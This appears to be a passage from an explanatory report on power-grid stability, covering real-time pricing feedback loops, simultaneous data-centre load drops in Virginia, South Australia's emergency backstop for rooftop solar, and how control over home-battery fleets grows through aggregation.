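*Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2011) analyses what happens when customers' devices respond to the wholesale price. In its basic model, the operator sets the price for the next five minutes from the demand in the last five. Customers adjust their demand to that price, and the operator uses the new demand to set the next price.

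Suppose the price in dollars per megawatt-hour is a tenth of the previous demand in megawatts, so the market balances at 1,000 MW and $100. A disturbance then raises the price to $110. With a weak response, customers use 5 MW less for every dollar above $100 and 5 MW more for every dollar below it. With a strong response, they change their use by 12 MW per dollar.

| Interval | Price, weak response | Demand, weak response | Price, strong response | Demand, strong response |
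|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $110.00 | 950 MW | $110.00 | 880 MW |
| 2 | $95.00 | 1,025 MW | $88.00 | 1,144 MW |
| 3 | $102.50 | 988 MW | $114.40 | 827 MW |
| 4 | $98.75 | 1,006 MW | $82.72 | 1,207 MW |

The weak response settles down, but the strong response overshoots by more each time, even though every customer is sensibly using less when power is expensive.

Price stability depends on how strongly customers respond to price compared with producers. Economists measure this response as elasticity, the percentage change in quantity for a 1% change in price. Near $100, supply in the example has an elasticity of 1, while demand has an elasticity of 0.5 in the weak case and 1.2 in the strong one (ignoring the minus sign). Roozbehani and colleagues proved that prices settle if R, the largest ratio of demand elasticity to supply elasticity at any price, is below one. A market can become much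 more erratic before it becomes unstable, because their upper limit on volatility grows in proportion to 1/(1 − R) and is five times as high when R is 0.9 as when it is 0.5.

A market can be stable with a ratio above one if part of the demand ignores the price, as in one example where the ratio reached 2. This suggests that a few price-following appliances are unlikely to do much harm. In a simulation where very little fixed demand remained, prices were about 51 times as volatile as without real-time pricing. In another, with different costs and 70% of the fixed demand still in place, demand was 2.3 times as volatile.

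Electric cars could raise the ratio. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Show Me the Money!* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2023), drivers' charging responded to price about ten times as strongly as household electricity use typically does. Appeals without payment had no detectable effect, and drivers went back to their old habits when the payments stopped.

Roozbehani and colleagues used theory and simulations, not observations of a real grid, and their model leaves out limits on power lines and generators. The model is least relevant to large batteries in Texas and the NEM, which submit offers, so the dispatch engine accounts for their response before it sets the price. It applies better to appliances that receive a price and adjust their own power use in response. Britain's proposed licence would not cover companies that only send out prices, so a very large group of such appliances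 could create this loop without anyone needing a licence.

### The third voltage dip

On 10 July 2024, about 1,500 MW of data-centre demand in northern Virginia dropped off the grid at the same time. Around 60 data centres were involved, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts*. Their own controls had moved them to backup power, and the utility had not disconnected any of them.

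NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* traces the event to a failed lightning arrester on a high-voltage line. Protective equipment disconnected the line almost at once, then tried several times to reconnect it from each end in case the fault had cleared. The fault remained, so the voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds, for no more than 66 milliseconds each time.

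Data centres switch to batteries when the voltage dips, and many return to grid power as soon as it recovers. But some also count the dips, and typically move to backup power after three within a minute and stay there until someone reconnects them by hand. In this event, the third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW of demand then left the grid and stayed off for hours.

The rule makes sense for one data centre, since three dips in a minute may mean that the power is about to fail. But the same dips reached every data centre in the area, and many used the same threshold. This is evidence about the danger of uniform settings rather than about learning, because a rule that counts to three is a very simple form of automatic control.

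Frequency rose only to 60.047 Hz, which NERC did not consider dangerous, and operators brought the voltage back to normal. In a larger event on 22 July 2026, about 3,800 MW of demand moved to backup power after another line fault. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, calls it the largest that PJM, the regional grid operator, has experienced. Frequency reached 60.092 Hz, and PJM brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes.

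This time the first disconnections appear to have caused more. According to PJM's preliminary findings, about 2,970 MW of load disconnected first. With less power flowing, the voltage rose, which caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. Another voltage dip may also have contributed, because the timeline from Dominion, the local utility, shows a failed attempt to reconnect the line ten seconds before the second group disconnected.

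These are not only data-centre problems. NERC (2026) has also reviewed cases in which cryptocurrency mines reduced their demand during ordinary line faults.

In July 2026, six days before the Virginia event, federal regulators ordered NERC to submit its first mandatory standards for large computing sites by the end of the year. PJM does not expect requirements for these sites to stay connected through brief disturbances until 2027.

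### One forecasting company and 34 power plants

In a comparable event in Australia on 19 August 2025, a software update at one forecasting company set the generation forecasts for 34 plants to zero, according to WattClarity's *AEMO declares Scheduling Error* (2025). Many wind and solar farms in the National Electricity Market pay such companies to forecast how much they can generate, and the dispatch engine run by the market operator, AEMO, uses those forecasts to set each farm's output target.

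The engine gave the plants targets of zero, but many kept generating almost as before, which created a surplus of about 1,550 MW, or 1,700 MW at one point. According to AEMO, as quoted by WattClarity, frequency left its normal band at 11.52 am, peaked at 50.21 Hz and took 19 minutes to return. The surplus was about as large as the demand lost in Virginia in 2024, but it moved the frequency roughly four times as far from normal, mainly because Australia's grid is much smaller than the one serving the eastern United States.

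Other plants helped limit the damage. WattClarity's *Three broader questions (re)triggered by the Frequency Spike* (2025) shows that coal, gas, hydro and battery plants together moved away from their targets in almost exactly the opposite direction to the wind and solar farms. AEMO also bought more frequency control. Once the forecasting company noticed the error, it withdrew all its forecasts, and AEMO's own forecasts replaced them automatically. The company has since changed how it releases updates.

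The forecasting method had little to do with the episode, since even a perfect model would have led to the same surplus if the update had replaced its output with zeros. Paul McArdle, WattClarity's principal author, asked whether the Nelson Review had focused on auto-bidders and given too little attention to forecasting companies.

### What the remedies cost

Random delays are easy to implement and need no network connection, so they still work when communications fail. They suit electric cars, water heaters and other devices that can wait, but not emergency frequency response, where the grid needs many batteries to act within a second or so. Droop settings can stop those batteries from all jumping to full power over a small disturbance.

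Ramp limits restrict how quickly demand may change. NERC recommends them in contracts with large users, because a data centre can cause as much trouble when it returns to the grid as when it leaves. In July 2026 the Virginia data centres returned within 30 minutes. At an even rate, their demand would have risen by about 127 MW a minute, nearly twice the rate of the 100,000 chargers with a ten-minute delay. A slower return means running backup generators for longer.

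Ramp limits would also stabilise the price loop, as Roozbehani and colleagues point out. But the limits make demand less useful in a shortage. If wind power falls suddenly, the operator may want every flexible device to respond at once.

A local network limit protects the wires in one street. Suppose a transformer has 14 kW to spare, enough for two 7 kW chargers. If five cars each need 21 kWh overnight, charging them all takes seven and a half hours. If ten cars need that much, it takes 15 hours, and some will not be fully charged by morning. The network company then has to either install a bigger transformer or accept the shortfall. Local limits also do little for the wider grid, since 100,000 chargers could start together while every street stays within its limit.

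In principle, prices could have the same effect if each household's price depended on the load on its own transformer. Bailey and colleagues doubt that customers or regulators would accept this. They also expect ordinary hourly prices to make local overloads worse, because the cheapest period would be shorter than eight hours and more cars would charge at once.

Central scheduling can protect both the local wires and the wider grid, as long as the scheduler has data on both. It needs drivers' consent, their departure times and a reliable connection to each car. Because one piece of software controls all the cars, a bad update could affect every one of them. If each charger responds to a lost connection by waiting for the cheap tariff, a failure at 9 pm would bring back the 700 MW jump at 10 pm. A safer default for disconnected chargers would be to start at a random time within the cheap hours.

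### Different suppliers and learning controllers

Using several suppliers reduces the damage from one supplier's mistake. If three companies had shared the 34 Australian plants equally, a bad update at one of them would have caused a surplus of roughly 500 MW instead of 1,550 MW.

Having several suppliers helps much less when their products react to the same signal. The Virginia data centres had several kinds of backup system, from large central batteries to small ones in each rack, and the dip-counting rule can run on either. To keep the systems from all responding at once, the owners would have needed to vary the settings as well as the equipment. They would have had to do this deliberately, because engineers at separate companies often choose the same round number.

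Learning controllers could make devices more or less likely to respond at once, depending on what they learn from. A charger that learns only from its owner's bill would not learn to avoid 10 pm, because every hour of the cheap period costs the same. It could learn to start later if an overloaded transformer also raised the bill, but someone would first have to measure the overload and put a price on it.

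If prices change every night, chargers that learn from them could keep shifting together from one hour to another. Suppose 2 am was cheap yesterday and many chargers learn to use it. Their demand makes 2 am expensive, so they all switch to 4 am the next night. This is a slower version of the price loop, and better forecasting may not stop it. Roozbehani and colleagues simulated forecasts that combined several past intervals instead of using only the latest one. Once the elasticity ratio rose above about 1.05, these forecasts no longer stabilised the market from every starting point, though they could still stabilise it after small disturbances at ratios up to about 3. Modern learned models are more flexible than these simple formulas, but each would have to predict the behaviour of other controllers that were also still learning.

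An aggregator or network company could check whether software has bunched a fleet's demand together or spread it out by comparing the fleet's peak with the peak that random start times would produce. In the example at the start of this section, chargers that picked a random start between 10 pm and 3 am would peak at 420 MW. If the same cars peaked at 600 MW under learning software, the software would have bunched their charging more than random choice does, however much money it saved each driver.

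## Emergency powers over rooftop solar, and what operators can see

The output of rooftop solar panels in a region also tends to rise and fall together, because they depend on the same sunshine. On a mild, sunny day they can supply most of a region's electricity, leaving little demand for the large power stations that help keep the grid stable. Several Australian states have therefore created an emergency backstop, a power to cut or limit the output of customers' solar systems remotely. South Australia first used its backstop for part of an afternoon in 2021, then on six days in November 2022.

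### Why too little demand is a problem

Large generators cannot run stably below a minimum output. South Australia needs a few of them running to keep voltage and frequency steady, so someone has to use the power they produce. AEMO tracks this through operational demand, which is roughly the demand left for larger plants after rooftop solar has met its share. The state can normally export surplus power to Victoria, but a line outage may prevent this. AEMO's *Maintaining operational demand in South Australia on 14 March 2021* (2021) explains that operational demand must then stay above a minimum.

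The other danger is that a fault on a high-voltage line can make many rooftop systems disconnect at once. AEMO's *Trip of South East* (2023), its report on the November 2022 emergency, estimates that a severe fault near Adelaide could disconnect 32% of rooftop solar and 13% of customers' demand. The grid would then suddenly be short by roughly

net loss = 0.32 × solar output − 0.13 × customers' demand

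Suppose panels are producing 1,600 MW and customers are using 1,900 MW. The net loss would be 265 MW. The operator could reduce it to 110 MW by switching off about 480 MW of solar. Achieving the same reduction by raising demand would take almost 1,200 MW of extra consumption.

### The first use, on 14 March 2021

Since 28 September 2020, anyone installing or upgrading a solar system in South Australia has had to appoint a "relevant agent", a company that can disconnect the system remotely in an emergency. Older systems are exempt unless they are upgraded.

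The power was first used less than six months later. The line outage mentioned earlier had left South Australia at risk of separation from the other states, so AEMO's 400 MW minimum for operational demand applied. Forecasts made before the outage showed demand staying above 500 MW. But rooftop solar produced about 150 MW more than AEMO had forecast the day before and supplied about three-quarters of the state's electricity that afternoon.

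Operational demand fell below 400 MW at 1.43 pm and reached a low of 347 MW. Under AEMO's procedure, staff were to act when a forecast fell below the limit, but the forecasts kept showing that demand would soon recover. The local network company, SA Power Networks, expected an order and began disconnecting solar at about 2.20 pm. AEMO gave the order at 2.31 pm, when demand was 30 MW below the limit, and demand passed 400 MW twelve minutes later. AEMO has since changed the procedure so that actual demand can also trigger an order.

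AEMO put the total reduction at 71 MW:

- 14 MW from household systems, through their agents
- 17 MW from larger systems that SA Power Networks controls directly
- 40 MW from raising the voltage on local networks.

Raising the voltage works because inverters switch off when the voltage at a house gets too high. SA Power Networks raises the voltage at substations, within safe limits, until some inverters disconnect. This needs no internet connection or agent, and it affects old systems as well as new ones.

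Only the 17 MW came from equipment that SA Power Networks could measure directly. The 14 MW was the full rated capacity of the systems that agents reported disconnecting. The company now assumes panels produce 73% of their rated capacity at such times, which would reduce that figure to about 10 MW. It estimated the 40 MW from field trials.

### Cut off for a week in November 2022

At 4.39 pm on 12 November 2022 a transmission tower collapsed and cut most of South Australia off from the other states. Repairs took until 19 November. During that week, AEMO calculated that the state could safely withstand a sudden loss of at most 190 MW. The failure of a large generator could account for 110 MW of that, so AEMO at first allowed only 70 to 80 MW for the net loss from rooftop solar.

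Nobody could measure solar output live, so AEMO set a minimum for operational demand rather than ordering a particular cut in solar output. SA Power Networks then switched off solar until demand reached that minimum.

| Date | Forecast solar peak | Minimum operational demand | Estimated solar cut | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 November | 1,338 MW | 714 MW | 400–600 MW | 10 hours |
| 14 November | 1,001 MW | 855 MW | 200–350 MW | 4 hours |
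| 15 November | 1,106 MW | 819 MW | 150–250 MW | 8 hours |
| 16 November | 1,152 MW | 827 MW | 160–200 MW | 9 hours |
| 17 November | 1,602 MW | 820 MW | 360–430 MW | 9 hours |
| 19 November | 1,288 MW | 812 MW | 380–520 MW | 7 hours |

The estimated cuts are the difference between forecast and actual demand, so any error in the forecast is also an error in the estimate. Scattered cloud made the estimate for 13 November especially uncertain. SA Power Networks had to appeal for help on social media that day, according to WattClarity.

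For 17 and 19 November, AEMO forecast that it would need a larger cut than SA Power Networks could deliver, so it found generators that could run safely at lower output. Losing one of them at that output would do less harm, which let AEMO raise the allowance for solar to 110 MW.

### Half the switches did not work

The larger solar systems, with a combined capacity of 244 MW, responded as expected. The household systems did much worse. By then South Australians had installed 517 MW under the 2020 rules, but SA Power Networks estimated that only 51% of it was set up properly and online. In routine tests, 75–80% of the properly installed systems responded. These figures imply that about 40% of the total, or roughly 200 MW, would respond to an instruction.

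During the emergency, agents' own reports implied that 25–42% of the systems responded. AEMO checked this against meter data from 38,313 homes and found that 35–53% had stopped exporting, depending on the day. The meter figures are probably too high, because some of those homes had no surplus to export and others had solar systems that high voltage had switched off.

Response rates also varied widely between agents. Some got 80–90% of their systems to respond, while others got only 10–20%, about what the higher voltage would have achieved by itself. Agents with their own mobile connections generally did better than those relying on customers' internet. Storm damage had cut power to 163,000 customers, and response rates were lowest on the first two days, when many were still without power or communications.

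Raising the voltage delivered at least two-thirds of the total reduction. AEMO concluded that it probably could not have kept the grid secure without this method, especially on 13, 17 and 19 November. But about 10–15% of solar systems kept switching on and off, because disconnecting the panels lowered the voltage enough for them to restart. SA Power Networks' *Solar curtailment for minimum system demand events* lists raised voltage as the last step, for panels that are still exporting after the other methods have been used.

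The emergency might have required smaller cuts if installers had set up the inverters correctly. AEMO said it had to cut solar output mainly because inverters complied poorly with the rules on staying connected through disturbances. Even among systems installed under the newest standard, about 8% appeared to disconnect when the tower fell, though the sample contained only 99 such systems.

### How an export limit reaches a house

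SA Power Networks was already testing a more precise method in 2022, using the adjustable export limits described earlier for Tesla's home batteries. The method uses a common communication standard called CSIP-AUS.

1. The installer connects the inverter to the internet and registers it with the local network company's server.
2. The inverter regularly asks the server for its current limit. In the South Australian trial it did so every five minutes.
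3. The inverter reduces its output if the house would otherwise export too much, then reports back to the server.
4. If the connection fails for long enough, the inverter falls back to a low limit stored in its own settings. In the trial this was 1.5 kW.

Suppose a house is using 1 kW and its panels could produce 6 kW.

| Instruction | Panels produce | Exchange with the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Export up to 10 kW | 6 kW | Exports 5 kW |
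| Export up to 1.5 kW | 2.5 kW | Exports 1.5 kW |
| Export nothing | 1 kW | None |
| Generate nothing | 0 kW | Buys 1 kW |

Under the 2020 rules, an agent could only switch a system off or stop its exports. With the newer method, the network company can ask for a partial reduction and choose which homes it affects. In the November 2022 emergency, systems in the trial took an average of 3 minutes and 27 seconds to respond.

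However, the trial covered less than 1 MW, and installation problems persisted despite the better technology. About 80% of correctly installed systems responded, but on most days these made up only about half of all systems approved for the trial. AEMO expected this to improve after July 2023, when South Australia began requiring new systems to support adjustable limits. Customers could then choose between an adjustable limit and a permanent limit of 1.5 kW.

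The fallback helps when storms damage communications, but it still allows some exports. If 100,000 houses lost contact, they could together export 150 MW. AEMO therefore considers the fallback inadequate by itself and wants a reliable way to reduce output to zero.

### Victoria, Queensland and New South Wales

By 2023 Queensland required a backstop for new systems of 10 kVA (roughly 10 kW) and above, a threshold that excludes many household systems. In December 2024, AEMO called for urgent action to extend the backstop to all new rooftop solar in the National Electricity Market, in *2024 minimum demand and emergency backstop* (2024). AEMO compared the backstop to the control that operators normally have over large generators, according to PV Tech's *AEMO calls for ‘emergency backstop’ on Australia’s NEM to manage rooftop solar* (2024).

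Victoria's requirement had begun two months earlier, on 1 October. It applies only to new and upgraded systems, according to *Victoria’s Emergency Backstop Mechanism for Solar*, a guide from the state's motoring club, RACV. Four and a half months later, the trade site SolarQuotes reported in *Problems With Victoria’s Emergency Backstop For Solar Drag On* that significant problems remained.

New South Wales planned to start its emergency backstop in mid-2026 with systems of up to 200 kW, according to the NSW Government's *Preparing for the NSW Emergency Backstop Mechanism* (2026). In May it postponed the start until late 2026, beginning in priority areas and reaching the whole state by early 2027, according to *NSW Emergency Backstop Mechanism CER Installer Portal Project Update 2* (2026). Installers will have to test each system's connection to the network company's server, as Ausgrid's *NSW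 Emergency Backstop Mechanism* explains. This test should catch many of the faults that South Australia discovered during an emergency, but it can't ensure that customers reconnect their inverters after changing their wifi passwords.

All these rules leave existing systems alone, so a state that starts late will have many panels it cannot switch off for years.

AEMO can also use large batteries to deal with low demand. It has directed the Torrens Island battery in South Australia for this purpose, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Grid security trumps battery storage economics as AEMO directs Torrens Island operations*. Modo Energy, cited in the same article, expects such episodes to become less common in the state as a new transmission link to New South Wales expands.

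The rules may change again. In July 2026 the AEMC began consulting on two proposals, described in *Minimum system load governance and market arrangements* (2026). The Clean Energy Council, an industry group, wants a reserve service for periods of very low demand. The Reliability Panel, which advises on reliability standards, has proposed changes to the framework for managing these periods and to the market's price floor.

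### What is installed, what it is doing and whether it will obey

An operator may know that a street has 40 solar systems but not how much power they are producing, or it may know their output but be unable to turn them down. Governments can fix one of these problems without fixing the other.

AEMO's Distributed Energy Resources Register is Australia's main record of what is installed. When AEMO checked the agents' performance in 2022, it had to leave out homes with inaccurate entries and homes listed under several agents. Poor records can also make a system impossible to control. SA Power Networks needs an inverter's serial number to set up remote disconnection, and said that most sites without a serial number would be uncontrollable in an emergency. It planned to refuse new approvals to installers who too often left out the numbers. The installer portal in New South Wales will send details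 to the register automatically, according to *NSW Emergency Backstop Project Update 1* (2025).

Live information was also poor in 2022. AEMO estimated rooftop output from a limited sample, with a half-hour delay. Its system overestimated how much solar the cuts had switched off, so it underestimated how much the grid could lose in a fault. As a result, AEMO bought slightly too little frequency control until staff corrected the figures by hand.

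By raising the voltage, SA Power Networks could reliably reduce solar output across whole suburbs, but it could not see which houses had switched off. AEMO's orders specified demand instead of solar output, so the company may also have switched off more panels than necessary when the demand forecast was wrong.

Spain and Portugal had a related problem when their grid collapsed on 28 April 2025. An official panel of 49 experts blamed a combination of factors, including poor voltage control and the rapid disconnection of generators, according to ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators (2026). The panel's final report also lists the behaviour of small generators as a factor and describes the situation as "compounded by limited observability", according to Balkan Green Energy News' *ENTSO-E publishes final report on 2025 Spain, Portugal blackout*.

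pv magazine reported that local network companies had no actual production data for generators below 1 MW, which were mainly rooftop solar. Two inverter manufacturers volunteered combined figures for their devices, but gaps in the data still prevented the experts from finding the cause of some disconnections.

These findings strongly support collecting better records, but they are weaker evidence that live data would have prevented the blackout, because the final collapse took only seconds. A remote switch for turning off solar would not have helped, since the grid was already losing generation too quickly. ENTSO-E's president, Damián Cortinas, said the problem was voltage control, not renewable energy, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*.

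### Consent, lost income and a shared point of failure

South Australians who install solar must choose an agent and cannot opt out of the scheme. By 2023, customers in Western Australia, which has a separate grid, could opt out if they permanently limited their exports and gave up all payment for them. Raising the voltage is harder to justify by consent, because it can switch off panels that people installed long before the rules existed.

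The loss to each household is usually small. If a home would have exported 4 kW for eight hours at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, a ban on exports costs the owner AU$1.60. If the network company switches the panels off completely, the home must also buy 8 kWh at 35 cents per kilowatt-hour, which adds AU$2.80. Banning exports is therefore much cheaper for the owner than disconnection, and it adds nearly as much demand to the grid.

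The losses are also unfair, because owners whose systems work properly lose income while those with faulty installations keep exporting. On 17 November 2022, 47% of the homes in AEMO's meter data were still exporting even though their agents had reported a response. SA Power Networks makes its voltage method less unfair by rotating most of the affected areas from one event to the next.

IEEFA, a research institute that studies energy finance, objects in *Blunt Instrument* to cutting off solar without compensation and argues that there are other ways to manage low demand. Batteries are an obvious candidate. South Australia's home batteries could store 812 MWh by the end of March 2026, according to pv magazine's *Solar break quarterly generation records in Australia in Q1* (2026). If they were all empty and charged steadily over four hours, they would add about 200 MW to demand, several times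 the shortfall of March 2021.

In practice, many batteries would already be full by midday unless their software delayed charging. IEEFA's argument is therefore convincing for days like the one in March 2021, provided someone pays battery owners to leave room. It is less convincing for November 2022, when the main danger was that many panels would disconnect at once. AEMO said raising demand could not have reduced that risk enough, which is consistent with the calculation at the start of this section.

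Remote control also creates a new way for many systems to fail together. If 200,000 homes are each exporting 4 kW when the network company's server fails, and they all fall back to 1.5 kW at once, the grid loses 500 MW. That is well over twice what South Australia could withstand in November 2022. AEMO acknowledged this danger and called for careful design of the fallback. The inverters could wait for a random delay, as Britain's car chargers do, and then reduce their exports gradually. But a slower fallback would take longer to help when a storm cuts communications and the grid has too much solar.

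### Whether it would stop a faulty battery fleet

A solar backstop could stop some kinds of misbehaviour by home batteries. If a software fault makes a fleet of batteries export when the grid already has too much power, a limit on each home's total exports will stop them, but an instruction that only disconnects the panels may leave the batteries running.

An export limit does not stop batteries from charging at the wrong time. If 100,000 batteries each start drawing 5 kW at 6 pm, they add 500 MW to demand. The network company would also need import limits, like those tested in Project EDGE. Even then, inverters that check for new limits every five minutes would respond too late to a fault that disturbs the grid within seconds.

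A backstop also cannot make a battery provide a service that its owner has sold. When South Australia separated from the national grid on 12 November 2022, about 42% of one manufacturer's home batteries in the state disconnected and stayed off for 75 seconds. A week later, about 70% of the manufacturer's batteries on the isolated grid disconnected, although voltage and frequency were still within normal limits. Some belonged to virtual power plants, which therefore failed to deliver the frequency services they had sold. A protection setting caused the disconnections, and the manufacturer has since disabled it on batteries in those virtual power plants.

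Emergency cuts to rooftop solar can also reduce the support that working batteries give the grid. AEMO's early analysis suggested that the cuts in November 2022 may have reduced the power available for frequency control from home and other local batteries by up to 30%, because high voltage had disconnected some of them and left others close to disconnecting. AEMO therefore wants network companies to be able to turn down individual solar systems without interfering with batteries that are helping the grid.

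The backstop would be most useful against a faulty fleet if its instructions reached the batteries by a separate route. If the aggregator and the network company both depend on the manufacturer's cloud service, a failure there could cause the fault and block the attempt to stop it. AEMO has recommended that governments and network companies consider backup control routes so that they could isolate compromised devices anywhere in the country.

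## Whether authority grows by aggregation or by explicit grant

Australian states created their solar backstops deliberately, through rules that specify who may switch panels off and when. Octopus Energy's control over car charging in Britain grew as individual drivers each let its software schedule one charger. By May 2024 about 150,000 had done so and the company claimed 1 GW of shiftable charging, though nobody had given the software permission to move that total.

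According to the aggregation argument, software at the grid edge mostly gains its power the way Octopus's software did. Each household, owner or supplier authorises something small, the total becomes large enough to affect the grid, and nobody responsible for the grid approves that total. An aggregator's managers may well have decided to build a large fleet, but that does not count as such approval, because they are responsible for its profits and not for the grid's frequency.

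The argument that authority grows by aggregation would be stronger if a fleet passed the size at which a single plant takes on duties to the grid operator but took on no new duties itself. It would be weaker if an operator or regulator limited the fleet's total size in advance or could refuse further growth. A rule that only requires companies to report their size falls in between, because the operator then knows the total but has not agreed to it.

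### How many batteries make a power station

In the NEM, a generator larger than 30 MW normally has to register as scheduled, according to Energy Innovation Toolkit's *Wholesale Demand Response Mechanism*, a government explainer. A scheduled generator must submit offers and follow AEMO's dispatch instructions. A single battery has the same duties from 5 MW. A fleet of home batteries has no equivalent threshold, whatever its size.

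The main American rule deals with the opposite problem, that wholesale markets used to shut out small fleets. In 2020 the federal energy regulator, FERC, adopted Order 2222, which requires the regional grid operators it oversees to admit fleets of small devices. The operators may not set the minimum fleet size above 100 kW. PJM's minimum is 100 kW, compared with 1 MW in the NEM, according to the consultancy Rennie Advisory (2025). Order 2222 gives fleets the right to take part but does not require them to, and it does not cover ERCOT's market.

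| Size | Number of 5 kW batteries | What the threshold means |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kW | 20 | Highest minimum size that Order 2222 allows for a fleet |
| 1 MW | 200 | Smallest fleet that can enter the NEM's wholesale market |
| 5 MW | 1,000 | A single battery in the NEM must join dispatch |
| 30 MW | 6,000 | A generator in the NEM must join dispatch |
| 35 MW | 7,000 | Highest exemption the British government is considering for its load-control licence |
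| 300 MW | 60,000 | Stricter British cyber-security rules could apply |

The British thresholds concern security and fair treatment of customers, and would not oblige a fleet to follow NESO's instructions.

The 37 MW South Australian fleet that AGL bought in 2025 had grown past both of the NEM's dispatch thresholds one house at a time, but no rule then required it to join the five-minute energy dispatch. AEMO had to register the fleet before it could sell frequency services, but the same batteries needed no explicit permission to supply energy outside that dispatch.

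At 5 kW each, the 500,000 batteries installed across Australia under the federal subsidy would add up to 2,500 MW. If 24% of them belonged to virtual power plants, as the ACCC's estimate for all owners suggests, companies would control 600 MW. If the share were 7%, as in Energy Consumers Australia's survey, they would control 175 MW.

These sums use the batteries' full power, which somewhat overstates a fleet's size. If a fifth of a fleet's capacity were offline or empty, the fleet would need 7,500 batteries to deliver 30 MW. Households also use much of the stored energy themselves, which is a fair reason to give a fleet lighter duties than a power station.

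### Australia's voluntary route into dispatch

In January 2023 AEMO asked the AEMC for a way to bring such fleets into dispatch. In response, the AEMC made the rule in *Integrating price-responsive resources into the NEM* (2024) on 19 December 2024. The rule created a voluntary "dispatch mode" for home-battery fleets, small generators and flexible loads, to start on 23 May 2027.

The operator of a fleet in dispatch mode can make it active, inactive or hibernating. When the fleet is active, the operator submits bids and must follow AEMO's instructions, as a large plant does. When it is inactive, the operator still submits energy bids but does not have to follow instructions for energy. A hibernating fleet leaves energy dispatch altogether for between 30 days and 18 months. Aggregators would compete for incentive payments of up to AU$50 million in total.

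The AEMC estimated that the reform would save AU$1.5–1.8 billion between 2025 and 2050, according to AEMO's *Rule change requests* (2026). AEMO would no longer have to guess how these resources would respond to prices, and could avoid buying power that the fleets were about to supply anyway.

In April 2026 AEMO paused the project. It blamed a shortage of specialists, who were also needed for 13 other reforms, and technical work that was harder than expected. Letting fleets switch between modes complicated the dispatch engine, and AEMO had to replace old systems before it could handle the expected number of home fleets. AEMO's *Integrating Price Responsive Resources into the NEM (IPRR)* adds that parts of the policy design were "too complex and costly to implement".

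On 28 August AEMO asked the AEMC to move the start to between 1 July and 30 November 2029. It proposes trials until then, under waivers from the Australian Energy Regulator. In 2027 a small group of generators below 30 MW, batteries below 5 MW and a few home fleets would join. AEMO would measure how well they followed instructions but would not enforce compliance. In 2028 it would add software for managing large portfolios and admit more home fleets.

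There is a reasonable case for the delay. Home fleets followed their own forecasts poorly in AEMO's earlier trial, and because the scheme is voluntary, a botched launch could put aggregators off joining. The Clean Energy Council (2026), an industry body, supported the staged approach, provided that taking part early made commercial sense and the participants resembled existing fleets.

But households will keep buying batteries. Even at half the recent pace, they would add 625,000 during a delay of two and a half years, or about 3,100 MW at 5 kW each. Only some would join a fleet, but the total is far more capacity than the trials are likely to include.

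A voluntary scheme would also miss many fleets after 2029. AEMO's *Price Responsive Reporting* acknowledges that many resources will be unable or unwilling to join. The Energy Efficiency Council's *Smarter Demand Stronger Grid* (2026) lists reasons that include eligibility rules, appliances' technical limits and too little benefit for customers. The NEM's existing voluntary scheme for large electricity users has stayed small. Energy Innovation Toolkit puts the scheme's benefits to dispatch at about AU$1.4 million a year, which is more than it costs to run but very little for a national market.

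### The plan to make visibility compulsory

The Nelson Review proposed going further and making these resources visible or dispatchable by 2030. Its chair, Nelson, calls rooftop solar, batteries and flexible demand "hidden" participants that increasingly respond to wholesale prices without being fully visible in dispatch.

The NEM Review's final report of December 2025 proposed duties that vary by resource, according to the law firm Mallesons' *NEM Review final report released*. All of these duties would fall on retailers and aggregators, not households.

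| Resource | Proposed duty |
|---|---|
| Groups of small stand-alone batteries above 5 MW | Follow dispatch instructions |
| Remotely controlled household fleets above 30 MW | Submit bids, with no duty to follow instructions |
| Smaller household fleets | Report to AEMO every quarter |
| Large commercial and industrial loads above 30 MW that respond to prices | Tell AEMO their intentions, or join the existing scheme for large users |

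The operator of a 40 MW fleet of home batteries would therefore have to show AEMO its plans but could depart from them, while the operator of a 6 MW group of stand-alone batteries would have to follow AEMO's instructions. The difference makes sense if home batteries serve their households first. However, the home fleet's bids would not be binding, so their reliability would depend on the forecasts behind them.

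Every state and federal energy minister except Queensland's agreed in principle to the review's main recommendations. They asked AEMO to design the compulsory scheme and report back by December 2026, according to AEMO's *Market Visibility Framework (MVF) consultation* (2026). In September, ministers put the wider market redesign on an accelerated timetable. *Incredibly ambitious* (Hannam, 2026) reports that decision and the release of a consultation paper.

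The two schemes' timetables are poorly aligned. The review's plan for household fleets relies on the inactive form of dispatch mode, which AEMO may not deliver until 30 November 2029. AEMO is looking for ways to use the same systems for both schemes. As of early October 2026, its request for a delay was pending with the AEMC, and the start date in the rules was still 23 May 2027.

This history mostly supports the aggregation argument. Home fleets grew first, and the authorities then began to work out what duties to place on them. Even under the compulsory scheme, a company crossing 30 MW would have to submit bids but would not need permission to keep growing.

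AEMO does have one stronger power under clause 3.8.2(e) of the NEM's rules, which allows it to make otherwise exempt participants join central dispatch when the security of the grid requires it. It can do this without waiting for new legislation, but to use the power well, it needs to know which fleets matter and have systems that can handle them. In Western Australia, AEMO published a guideline in early 2023 for finding out about virtual power plants that can move "material amounts of energy".

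### Where someone did decide

In several of the cases, owners explicitly granted the authority rather than letting it grow by aggregation. Google chose in 2018 to let software control the cooling in its own data centres. The owner of the Hornsdale battery agreed the battery's droop setting with AEMO and signed a contract with the state for most of its power. The owners of other large batteries choose whether to use bidding software, and they are responsible under the rules for its bids.

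The Texas pilot is the best counterexample, because it uses the same kind of home batteries as the Australian fleets. ERCOT caps the total capacity that can take part, and has raised the cap as the fleets have grown. A grid operator can therefore approve the total explicitly without treating every house as a power station. But ERCOT's approval covers only the pilot, and companies such as Base Power can still trade with batteries outside it.

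Other explicit rules do little to limit size. Britain's planned licence would require a company to be fit to control devices, without setting a maximum number. The NEM's bidding rules make an owner liable for misleading bids but don't limit how large an honest company can grow. They establish who is responsible for an action, while the aggregation argument is about who agreed to its scale.

Explicit permission from each household is also weak support for control over thousands of homes if some customers did not know what they were allowing. In Colorado, for example, some Xcel customers did not know that the company could lock them out of their thermostats.

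### Control through updates and shared platforms

A third description is that authority passes to the companies that supply the software. An owner may choose the initial settings, but a vendor that can update the software can change what those settings do or replace them.

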